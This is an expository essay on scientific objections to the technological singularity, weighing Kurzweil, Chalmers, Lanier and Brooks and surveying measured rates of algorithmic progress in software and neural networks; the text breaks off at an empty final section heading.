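# Three Scientific Objections to the Singularity: Software, Quantum and Analog Brains, and the Church-Turing Thesis

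## The forecast and the three objections

The technological singularity is a forecast period in which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The forecast depends on machines reaching human intelligence and then passing it. Critics have offered three scientific reasons to think this will happen late or not at all. First, good software is harder to get than fast hardware. Second, the brain may work by analog or quantum processes that digital computers lack. Third, no computer can solve some problems, even though they are well defined and have definite answers.

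### A forecast with dates

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion.

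Forty years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, by the end of the 2020s, and he usually gives the year as 2029. In a later interview with the American radio programme Science Friday, he kept both years but thought computers would probably pass the test sooner.

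Kurzweil derives the year 2045 from projections about computer hardware. He estimates that reproducing one human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would take 10²⁶. He expects that the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that soon afterward a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. One year's new machines would then match the raw capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not count that as the Singularity, which he places later, when a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects this by the mid-2040s, and a year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

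That sum does not include software. For that, Kurzweil relies on reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan its regions, work out what each one computes, and run mathematical models of them on fast machines. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on both the growth of hardware and the decoding of the brain. However, the language models of the 2020s came from machine learning without any such decoding, so a failure to reverse engineer the brain would not by itself make the forecast wrong.

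### Chalmers's three steps

It helps to have the argument without Kurzweil's dates. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies a version in which "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

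1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step applies only if no war, ban or loss of interest stops the work.

Chalmers gives two arguments for step 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour from its measured structure and cell properties. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster, perhaps by machine learning or by evolving computer programs through variation and selection.

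Step 2 depends on how the first AI is created. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and the improved version should be more intelligent. Chalmers concedes that emulation is different, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. An emulation would have to help by running faster or by teaching researchers how thinking works.

Step 3 is Good's explosion, and it needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. He recognises that this could fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain led to only 5 per cent in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. The total gain would then be little more than a fifth, and there would be no explosion. This difficulty is serious, but it is separate from the three scientific objections,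 which bear mainly on step 1.

### The objections at their strongest

The software objection challenges the words "before long" in the forecast. Its supporters say that computing speed has improved exponentially but software has not, and that a machine as fast as a brain still cannot think without the right program. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made this argument. Kurzweil quotes him as calling software "brittle" and accusing optimists of expecting the programs to turn up without saying how. Kurzweil answers that the programs will come from reverse engineering, and that software is also improving, though more slowly than hardware. Chalmers shares the critics' concern about software, which he calls the biggest bottleneck, so he distrusts extrapolation from hardware. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before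 2100 at over one half.

The second objection concerns what the brain is made of and how it works. A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre when those signals are strong enough together. At a synapse, the junction with the next cell, the pulse typically releases chemicals that make that cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has around a hundred trillion synapses. The pulse is close to all-or-nothing, but its exact timing and the strength of each synapse vary by degrees.

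A digital machine works with separate symbols, in practice bits that are either 0 or 1, while an analog machine computes with quantities that vary continuously, such as a voltage. The zoologist Thomas Ray, whom Kurzweil quotes at length, argues that a metal computer runs on fundamentally different dynamics from a brain and "could never precisely and exactly 'copy'" what a brain does. Ray adds that the brain's chemistry is part of its computing, because the bloodstream feeds the neurons and also carries hormones that act as signals. The strongest form of this objection is that a digital model must round off every quantity, and small errors can grow until the model no longer behaves like the brain.

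Kurzweil replies that a digital machine can represent an analog quantity to any desired precision, and that a copy only has to be close enough for its purpose. Whether that is sufficient depends on the brain's own noise, which neuroscientists can measure. If the random variation in the cells is much larger than the rounding error, the brain cannot be using the digits that rounding discards.

The quantum version of the objection concerns processes at a smaller scale than neurons and synapses. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would exclude one another in an everyday object. Contact with the surroundings destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence, which is generally fast in warm, crowded surroundings. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that superpositions nevertheless play a useful role inside microtubules,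 hollow protein tubes that help neurons and other cells keep their shape. In their theory, Orch OR, these quantum events are the source of consciousness. If they are right, even a precise model of every neuron and synapse leaves out the processes that produce consciousness. Kurzweil quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd for the usual reply, that the brain is a "hot, wet place" and poorly suited to quantum computing.

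Both versions challenge the emulation argument, but they challenge the evolutionary argument only if the critic adds that any kind of intelligence needs the brain's special processes. Kurzweil's case is more vulnerable to them than Chalmers's because Kurzweil relies on the brain for his software.

The third objection starts from mathematics. A Turing machine is the model of step-by-step calculation that Alan Turing published in 1936. It has an unlimited tape, divided into squares, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule comes next. A Turing machine is slow, but it can run any program that a modern computer can. Turing proved that for some problems no such machine gives the right answer in every case. One example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any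 program and any input, whether the program ever stops.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate with pencil and paper by following a fixed procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea. Church and Turing started from very different definitions and arrived at the same set of calculable functions, which is much of the evidence for the thesis. The original thesis covers only routine calculation and leaves open what a brain, or any other physical object, might do. The Physical Church-Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. Kurzweil's "weak" and "strong" interpretations, one about all machines and one about human thought, both go beyond the original.

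The critic argues from these results that computers cannot solve certain problems, that people can, and that computers will therefore never match people. Kurzweil states the argument without naming anyone who holds it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and Penrose are the best-known defenders of a closely related argument, which starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. If the critic's argument is sound, no digital computer can reach human level, whether through emulation, evolution or any other method. Its weakest part is the claim that people can solve these problems. Kurzweil points out that people cannot solve every case of an unsolvable problem either. They make educated guesses and use methods that sometimes work, and machines can do the same.

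Chalmers has a different reply, which also covers the quantum brain. His three steps don't require the AI to be a digital computer. Penrose treats the brain as a physical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If brains can use such processes, engineers may learn to build devices that use them too. AI would then still be possible but would take longer to develop, because decades of progress in digital chips would help little in building this new kind of machine.

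### Four things an objection may deny

A critic may deny that the Singularity will come when predicted, that machines can ever be as intelligent as people, that anyone could copy a particular mind into a machine, or that a machine could be conscious. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

Kurzweil calculates how much later hardware would match the brain if microtubules made each neuron more complex than current models assume. On his projection of computing power, a thousandfold increase in complexity would delay the date by only about nine years, a millionfold increase by seventeen, and a billionfold increase by about twenty-four. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the brain does more computing than neuroscientists have counted. It does not answer Penrose, who holds that what happens in the microtubules is not computable at all, so no amount of extra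 digital hardware would help.

Copying a mind, or "uploading" it, requires much more than building an intelligent machine, which can use any design that works, because the copy has to reproduce the details of one person's brain. One obstacle is that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Kurzweil thinks the copy needn't be perfect, only as close to the original as people are to themselves a minute earlier. Chalmers separates the remaining issues into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and no scan can answer the second, however detailed.

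Chalmers also separates intelligence from consciousness. He measures intelligence in his argument wholly by behaviour, so a machine that acted superintelligently but felt nothing would still count as AI++ and would still transform the world. He does think that a machine could be conscious, and he asks the reader to imagine a surgeon replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did. The patient's behaviour never changes. He finds it implausible that experience would vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade away without the patient noticing. But the thought experiment assumes that such devices are possible, and he grants that if a neuron's responses are not computable, no digital device could duplicate them. The analog and quantum objections, if true, would therefore seriously weaken this argument for machine consciousness.

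In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by strength and by whether they concern a system's input-output mapping (which answers it gives), its algorithm (how it gets them) or its physical makeup. An objection of degree 1 is a challenge to the theory that computation determines consciousness, but it leaves digital consciousness possible. If correct, an objection of degree 2 makes digital consciousness unlikely in practice, and one of degree 3 makes it impossible.

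Campero and colleagues place the argument from Gödel at the level of input and output, with degree 3, because according to the argument, people can reach answers that no digital machine can. They also give degree 3 to the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, but place it at the level of the algorithm. They list quantum properties under physical makeup. The difference between the first two levels matters a great deal for the Singularity, because someone who objects only to the algorithm can grant that a digital machine would give all the same answers by another procedure. By Chalmers's measure, that machine is just as intelligent. The claim about consciousness applies only to digital machines, and Campero and colleagues note that it leaves room for neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the workings of neurons.

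Likewise, software problems could delay intelligent machines for a century, but the delay would not be evidence about whether those machines, once built, would feel anything. Campero and colleagues also find that critics draw different conclusions from similar considerations. Some think the mathematics of chaotic systems shows that no computer can reproduce what consciousness requires, while others think it shows only that the computer must be analog. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about which objections succeed, so their scheme can be used to identify what a critic means but not to decide whether the critic is right.

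### The evidence that bears on each

The evidence on software includes programmers' experience, which is detailed but comes mostly from writing programs by hand. Measurements of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, directly test whether software stands still while hardware improves. Trials and field records of AI that writes software are relevant to Chalmers's later steps as well as his first, because a system that programs well could help remove the bottleneck that slows the development of its successors.

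Evidence about the analog brain comes from recordings of neurons, which show how precisely cells signal and how much noise they tolerate, and from simulations, which show how much detail a model needs before it behaves like the cell. For the quantum brain, physicists can calculate how long a superposition would last in a microtubule at body temperature, and laboratories can test microtubules directly or study how anaesthetics affect them. Penrose and Hameroff's theory needs a long-lived superposition, but even if the brain contains one, it might not use it in thinking.

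Mathematicians have proved that there are problems no Turing machine can solve, but the proof does not show whether people can solve them. The performance of machines on hard mathematics is useful evidence on that question, though weaker than proof, because a computer can solve any number of difficult problems without exceeding Turing's limit. Its successes can still make it harder to name a piece of mathematics that people can do and machines cannot.

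## What programmers' experience says about the software problem

The software objection comes from programmers, whose evidence is mostly their own work experience. Its best-known version is in Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). Lanier accepted Moore's Law, the trend of computer chips doubling in speed for a given price about every eighteen months, but disputed that programs were improving too. He called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that faster machines had not made people much better at writing software.

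### Lanier's question

Lanier thought programs were in some ways getting worse, because they grew to use up whatever speed and memory new chips provided. For example, his laptop from around 1990 took about an hour to index its files so that he could search them by content. His laptop in 2000 was far faster and held far more, but the same job ran overnight.

The explanation is partly mathematical. Suppose the number of files and the speed of the chip both double. The job takes as long as before if the work grows in proportion to the number of files, but twice as long if it grows with the square of that number, because the chip is only twice as fast and has four times as much work to do. Lanier pointed out that few of the most important algorithms have workloads that grow only in proportion to their input. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data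 off the disks, so a faster chip could still have to wait for data.

Lanier also attributes the problem to how people build large programs. Software is brittle, meaning that it "breaks before it bends": a small mismatch between two parts can stop the whole program. As a program grows, more of it is old code from other settings, and programmers spend more of their time on incompatibilities. Planning ahead would help whoever changes the program next, but it is slow and expensive, and faster chips create pressure for faster releases. Lanier predicted that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would one day be busy maintaining computers.

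The Singularity requires somebody to write the first program able to design its own successors, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. Some of his colleagues hoped to evolve such software instead. He had enjoyed taking part in that research, but after more than a decade it had produced impressive isolated results without improving software in general.

Lanier said that the most important question for these forecasts was whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software. He leaned towards the second answer, though he offered only what he called metaphorical support for it. In every case he knew, things that could change quickly could not change much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and a programmer can write a small web program in an afternoon, but it will look much like all the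 others. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but wrote that Moore's Law would not overcome the problems with software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

### Brooks's arithmetic

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) had already argued that the difficulty is intrinsic. He divides programming into essential and accidental work. The essential work is deciding exactly what the program must do, designing the interlocking concepts that will do it, and testing them. The accidental work is whatever today's tools impose, such as expressing the design in a programming language or waiting for a slow machine.

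If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of the total effort, then removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). When half the effort is accidental, better tools can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain needs *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left. Earlier advances had already removed a good deal of it. High-level languages let programmers write in something closer to mathematics or English than to machine instructions, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain. But a language can remove only the labour of expressing a design, not the labour of producing it.

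Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Programs are unusually complex for their size because programmers merge similar parts, so a bigger program has more distinct parts. Programs must also conform to the arbitrary conventions of the institutions and other systems around them. Users keep asking for changes to successful programs. Finally, software has no shape in space, so a programmer cannot check it against a floor plan as an architect can check a building.

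He predicted only that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years, which is a narrower claim than people who cite him often suppose. He expected steady work on many fronts to bring such a gain eventually. He also thought that hardware was the anomaly. Its price-performance had improved a millionfold in thirty years, doubling every eighteen months, and no other technology had ever improved at a similar rate. Software can therefore improve at a respectable rate and still lag far behind hardware, so the lag is poor evidence of stagnation.

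Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to be the exception, but he was thinking mostly of 1980s AI, in which programmers interviewed human experts and wrote down their rules of thumb. Such a program is as hard to design as any other.

### From programs to brains

Thomas Ray extended the complaint to the program that a thinking machine would need. Kurzweil quotes him listing satellites, space shuttles, the Pentium chip and computer operating systems as creations with alarming failure rates. The largest programs already contained tens of millions of lines, and Ray thought it unlikely that people could manage hundreds of millions or billions. He put the brain's complexity at billions of lines, so he concluded that people might be unable to write a program to match it.

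In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument about neuroscience in an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argue that there are three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They also argue that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of research. AI Impacts judges that the article supports its claims too thinly for anyone to evaluate them.

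Its best-known idea is the "complexity brake", in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. The more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. The brain would be an extreme case, because evolution has shaped every structure in it for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Brooks had drawn the same contrast between hardware, which is full of repeated parts, and software, which is not. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how much of the brain is repetition. Kurzweil's counterexample is the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. By his account, a few genes build it by repeating one pattern of four cell types billions of times with small random variations.

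### Kurzweil's replies

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered Lanier directly. He repeated most of that answer, with additions, in his 2005 book, which he wrote partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud". In *Kurzweil Responds*, his reply to Allen and Greaves's article, Kurzweil (2011) complained that they had ignored the book. His case therefore rests mainly on the 2001 and 2005 replies.

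Kurzweil's first point was that reliable complex software exists. Programs land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, and he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. He was answering Lanier's statement that getting computers to do complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way" is "essentially impossible". But Kurzweil left out Lanier's next sentence, "We can only approximate this goal, and only at great expense." Landing software fits that description well. Its makers know exactly what it has to do, they spend heavily on testing it, and nobody modifies it casually. The example is a sound reply to Ray, who wrote as though complex systems normally fail, but a weaker one to Lanier, who asked for programs that are reliable and also easy to change.

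Kurzweil had a better answer to the complaint about speed. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs respond slowly because users keep demanding new functions, and that if they stopped asking, faster chips would soon remove the delays. This probably applies to the laptop too, which had a much larger disk to index.

He also pointed to speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 package recognized a thousand words and needed three hours of training on its owner's voice. By about 2000, a $50 package recognized a hundred thousand words and needed five minutes of training. But the improvement came from faster chips as well as better programs, and speech recognition is one of the exceptions Lanier had allowed.

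In reply, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. He based this on his own projects, in which three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months. If the modern team is three people working for three months, productivity rose sixteenfold and doubled a little more slowly than every six years. If it is four people working for four months, productivity rose ninefold and doubled nearly every eight years. The estimate roughly follows from the comparison, but the comparison relies on Kurzweil's recollection of projects that may not have been equally hard. He published it in 2001 and again in 2005 without changing the "25 years".

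Even if the figure is right, it does not contradict Brooks. Doubling every six years gives a little more than a threefold gain in a decade from all causes combined, and Brooks had denied only that one invention would bring a tenfold gain in that time. Over forty years, the same rate would make programmers about a hundred times as productive, while yearly doubling would make hardware a trillion times better. Productivity also measures how quickly people can build programs that they know how to specify, and in 2005 nobody knew how to specify a program that thinks.

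### The size of the genome

Kurzweil answered Ray's billions of lines by arguing that the brain's design is much smaller than the brain. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he thought it would compress to between 30 and 100 million (in 2001 he had said 23 million), of which perhaps two thirds describe the brain. Some commercial programs are longer. He estimated that a mature brain contains thousands of trillions of bytes of information, so the genome cannot list every connection. It specifies growth processes that begin with a good deal of randomness, and experience then organises the result.

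A compressed file is useless without the program that unpacks it, and the byte count leaves that program out. The genome's equivalent is a living cell, which already contains the machinery to read genes and build proteins, together with the physics that makes each protein fold into its shape. A body and years of contact with the world then supply most of what the adult brain knows. Kurzweil mentions the supporting molecules and the learning, but his total includes neither.

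A short design can also be very hard to find. Kurzweil compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture produced by repeating the formula *Z* = *Z*² + *C*. The picture is easy to draw from the formula, but someone who had only the picture would struggle to recover the formula. A neuroscientist looking at a brain is in that position.

The biologist PZ Myers was harsher, calling the argument for simplicity deeply flawed in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He also called it irrelevant, since Kurzweil by then agreed that decoding the genome would not yield the information needed to build a brain. I would be less harsh in one respect, because the genome does show that a system can become enormously complex without anyone specifying each part. That is enough to undermine Ray's assumption that programmers would have to write billions of lines of code.

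### The plan to reverse engineer the brain

All of these replies rely on reverse engineering the brain, and Kurzweil grew more optimistic about doing so. In 2001 he expected detailed models of every brain region within thirty years, and in 2005 within twenty. His best evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. When Watts used the models as the first stage of a speech recogniser, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier recognisers could not do.

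Myers objects that Kurzweil never says how much of the brain scientists already understand. Without that figure, nobody can work out when exponential growth in knowledge will lead to a full understanding. Myers remarks that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but will not make him a millionaire in twenty years. Counting brain regions does not provide the figure, because researchers can test a model of early hearing against experiments on listeners but have no comparable test for whatever region helps a person plan a career.

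Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, tries to avoid the difficulty by arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. If so, the complexity brake would slow brain science but would not stop people from copying a brain. However, whoever builds the scanner has to know which features of a neuron to record, and that takes some understanding of how neurons work.

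### Software that learns

Neither side in 2000 gave much weight to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building something equivalent from scratch, and machine learning has since made it the main one. The programmer sets up a neural network, which is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the word that actually follows a probability *p*, its error is *L* = −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The training program then adjusts every weight *w* by the rule

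new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each adjustment makes the error slightly smaller, and the program repeats it over an enormous amount of text. The instructions for this are short, and the resulting behaviour is in the weights, which nobody writes.

Training a network avoids the most important complaint for the Singularity, that people would have to write an intelligent program by hand. It also reduces Brooks's problem with complexity, because a network is built largely from repeated parts and the irregular detail comes from the data. Lanier's rule about fast and slow change also holds up poorly, since one training procedure can produce a translator or a chess player, depending on what it learns from. Training also differs from the blind evolution he distrusted,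 because the program uses the slope to determine which way to move each weight. Kurzweil partly anticipated this in 2001, when he recommended neural networks and similar methods for building complex systems without the brittleness of hand-written logic, though he expected brain research to show engineers how to use them.

Other complaints still apply. A conventional program often fails by stopping, while a trained network can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and its designers cannot reliably predict which inputs will cause this. Kurzweil himself wrote that such systems behave in ways their designers cannot predict. He meant this as praise, but unpredictability is a serious drawback in any system that has to be dependable.

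Neural networks are also still hard to modify. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary code to particular lines and change them. In a network, the cause may be spread over a vast number of weights, so engineers generally have to retrain it, which may disrupt something that used to work. Lanier complained in 2000 that AI was becoming a craft whose practitioners no longer cared how their creations worked. His complaint describes a real problem with learned software, although the craft went much further than he expected.

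Brooks's essential work also remains. Someone must still decide what the system should do, choose data and a measure of error that express that goal, and test the result. So part of the answer to Lanier's question is that much of the unwieldiness came from one way of making software, in which people write out every rule.

### Experts who disagree

Lanier and Kurzweil had both spent decades with computers and drew opposite conclusions. *The mythical silver bullet* recounts that Brooks returned to his prediction in 1995 and judged that it had held. But the programmer Brad Cox rejects the main conclusion of Brooks's essay in a preface to it, and he founded a company based on that disagreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks Kurzweil's forecasts are much too confident, but he grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that his own experience influences his view as much as Kurzweil's experience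 influences Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil attributes such doubts to "engineer's pessimism", in which people absorbed in today's difficulties underestimate how fast their field will move. He cites biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that anyone would finish in fifteen. If output doubles every year, the whole job takes less than fourteen years. The example is a good warning against assuming that today's pace will continue, but sequencing is one operation repeated many times, and Brooks's point was that a larger program is not a repetition of a smaller one. Kurzweil also chose a case in which the pessimists were wrong, and Lanier could reply with the decades in which AI researchers had tried and failed to give computers common sense.

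Programmers' experience is good evidence about the methods they have used. Lanier knew why large hand-written programs break, and his account is still convincing. But programmers' experience is much weaker evidence about how fast a whole field is improving, because each programmer sees only a few projects, and weaker still about methods nobody has tried on a large scale. Lanier recognised this when he asked what a computer a million times faster than his own could do, and admitted that nobody in 2000 could find out by experiment.

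## Measured gains in algorithms

Lanier's laptop and Kurzweil's programming teams are individual cases, and the hardware in both changed along with the software. Researchers measure algorithmic progress separately by choosing a fixed result, such as solving a given equation or recognising a given share of a set of photographs, and recording how much less computation it takes each year. A faster chip does not affect this measure, because it performs the same number of operations in less time.

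Researchers report this fall in several units, which are easy to convert. If the computation needed falls by a factor *F* over *n* years, the yearly factor is *g* = *F*^(1/*n*), and efficiency doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. Kurzweil's six-year doubling of programmers' productivity is a yearly factor of 2^(1/6), a gain of 12 per cent. A gain of 38 per cent a year doubles efficiency in about 26 months, and a factor of 3 a year doubles it in about 7.6 months.

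### Kurzweil's example

Kurzweil relies mainly on one kind of partial differential equation, which describes how a quantity such as temperature varies through space. A program solves it approximately on a three-dimensional grid with 64 points along each side, or about 262,000 in all. Citing the computer scientist Jon Bentley, Kurzweil says the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. On the same machine, a job that took one second with the 1985 method would have taken three and a half days with the 1945 method. Kurzweil gives the rate of improvement as 38 per cent a year, though a factor of 300,000 over 40 years implies about 37.

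This gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that only hardware improves. It is still slower than the hardware trend Brooks described, a doubling every eighteen months, or 59 per cent a year. Kurzweil's other examples include the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. A 1965 method cut the operations for a signal of 1,024 samples by a factor of about two hundred, and a later refinement raised that factor to eight hundred.

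Kurzweil wrote that these examples "are not anomalies" and that most algorithms that do heavy computing had improved significantly. He offered more examples but no survey. He conceded that software improves less predictably than hardware, and said his forecast did not depend on it.

### Was the example typical?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. She concluded that in many of these areas the gains from better algorithms had been between 50 and 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about fifty points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain roughly half of that.

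The rates of improvement varied widely. Programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. In competitions for Boolean satisfiability, where a program must decide whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions, the gain was only 5 to 15 per cent a year.

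Grace warned that the fast cases were probably unrepresentative, because people notice a problem after it has seen rapid progress. The most dramatic figure she quotes is for simulations of magnetic "spin" systems between 1970 and 1995, where hardware brought a thousandfold gain and algorithms a further ten-millionfold. That figure comes from a report arguing for more investment in large simulations. The satisfiability competitions are better evidence because their organisers planned them before anyone knew the results. Surveys that picked satisfiability problems afterwards found faster progress. Kurzweil's equation is also an example chosen afterwards.

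In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) took a broader sample from 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, *n*. Going from *n*² steps to *n* log *n*, for example, cuts the work for a million items by a factor of about 50,000.

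About half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because the first method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. The rest depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem (*n*) | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
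| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Kurzweil's 38 per cent is more than twice the median for a problem the size of his grid, which has fewer than a million points. His claim about "most" core algorithms was also too strong. But some families of algorithms have not improved because the first method was already the best mathematically possible, so their lack of progress does not support the critics of software.

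Sherry and Thompson also found that progress comes in large, rare steps, while Grace found fairly smooth curves. The results differ largely because Grace followed working programs, whose developers make many small improvements, while Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in the growth rate, which always appear as jumps. Their survey also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, including neural networks, which now matter most to the Singularity.

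### Rates for neural networks

In Grace's study, machine learning accuracy was rising more and more slowly in many areas, although some vision tasks had begun to improve faster. AI Impacts later added that her findings went only up to 2013 and that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much computation it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could train a network to that accuracy with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, doubling every 15 months.

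For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of error in predicting text fell. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their central estimate as a halving every 8.4 months, or nearly a factor of 3 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which closely matches that interval.

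Prediction error is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and developers now care more about scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Those tests are poor yardsticks over long periods, because new models soon reach nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. The work came from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. They assumed that a model of ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* gets the score

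score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises for that test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because the tests overlap, the researchers can compare two models that never took the same one.

They then related ability to the computation *F* used in training:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the method. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same ability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. With Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year, so efficiency doubles in under five months.

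This estimate is extremely uncertain, mainly because of *k*. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. The first two generations imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, and the third implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The researchers distrust the third figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

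Some estimates are higher still. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year, citing work by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher's estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how much less computation later developers need to match a level already reached.

### Why the estimates disagree

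Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because later developers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient because the measurement counts only its own training computation, not the large model's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

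The newest frontier models have both the best methods and the most computation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their performance. According to a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could make the estimated progress about ten times smaller. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating *k* within each Llama generation, where the method stays the same, but that left them with very little data.

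Studies that use different methods can reach opposite conclusions about whether algorithms or computation matters more. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that, slightly more than half. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to computation, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 in its data, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers brought a factor of only 7.5. But it also finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the computation they need for the same ability, so much algorithmic progress may be private. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, which helps explain why catch-up estimates are so high.

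### Gains that appear only at large scale

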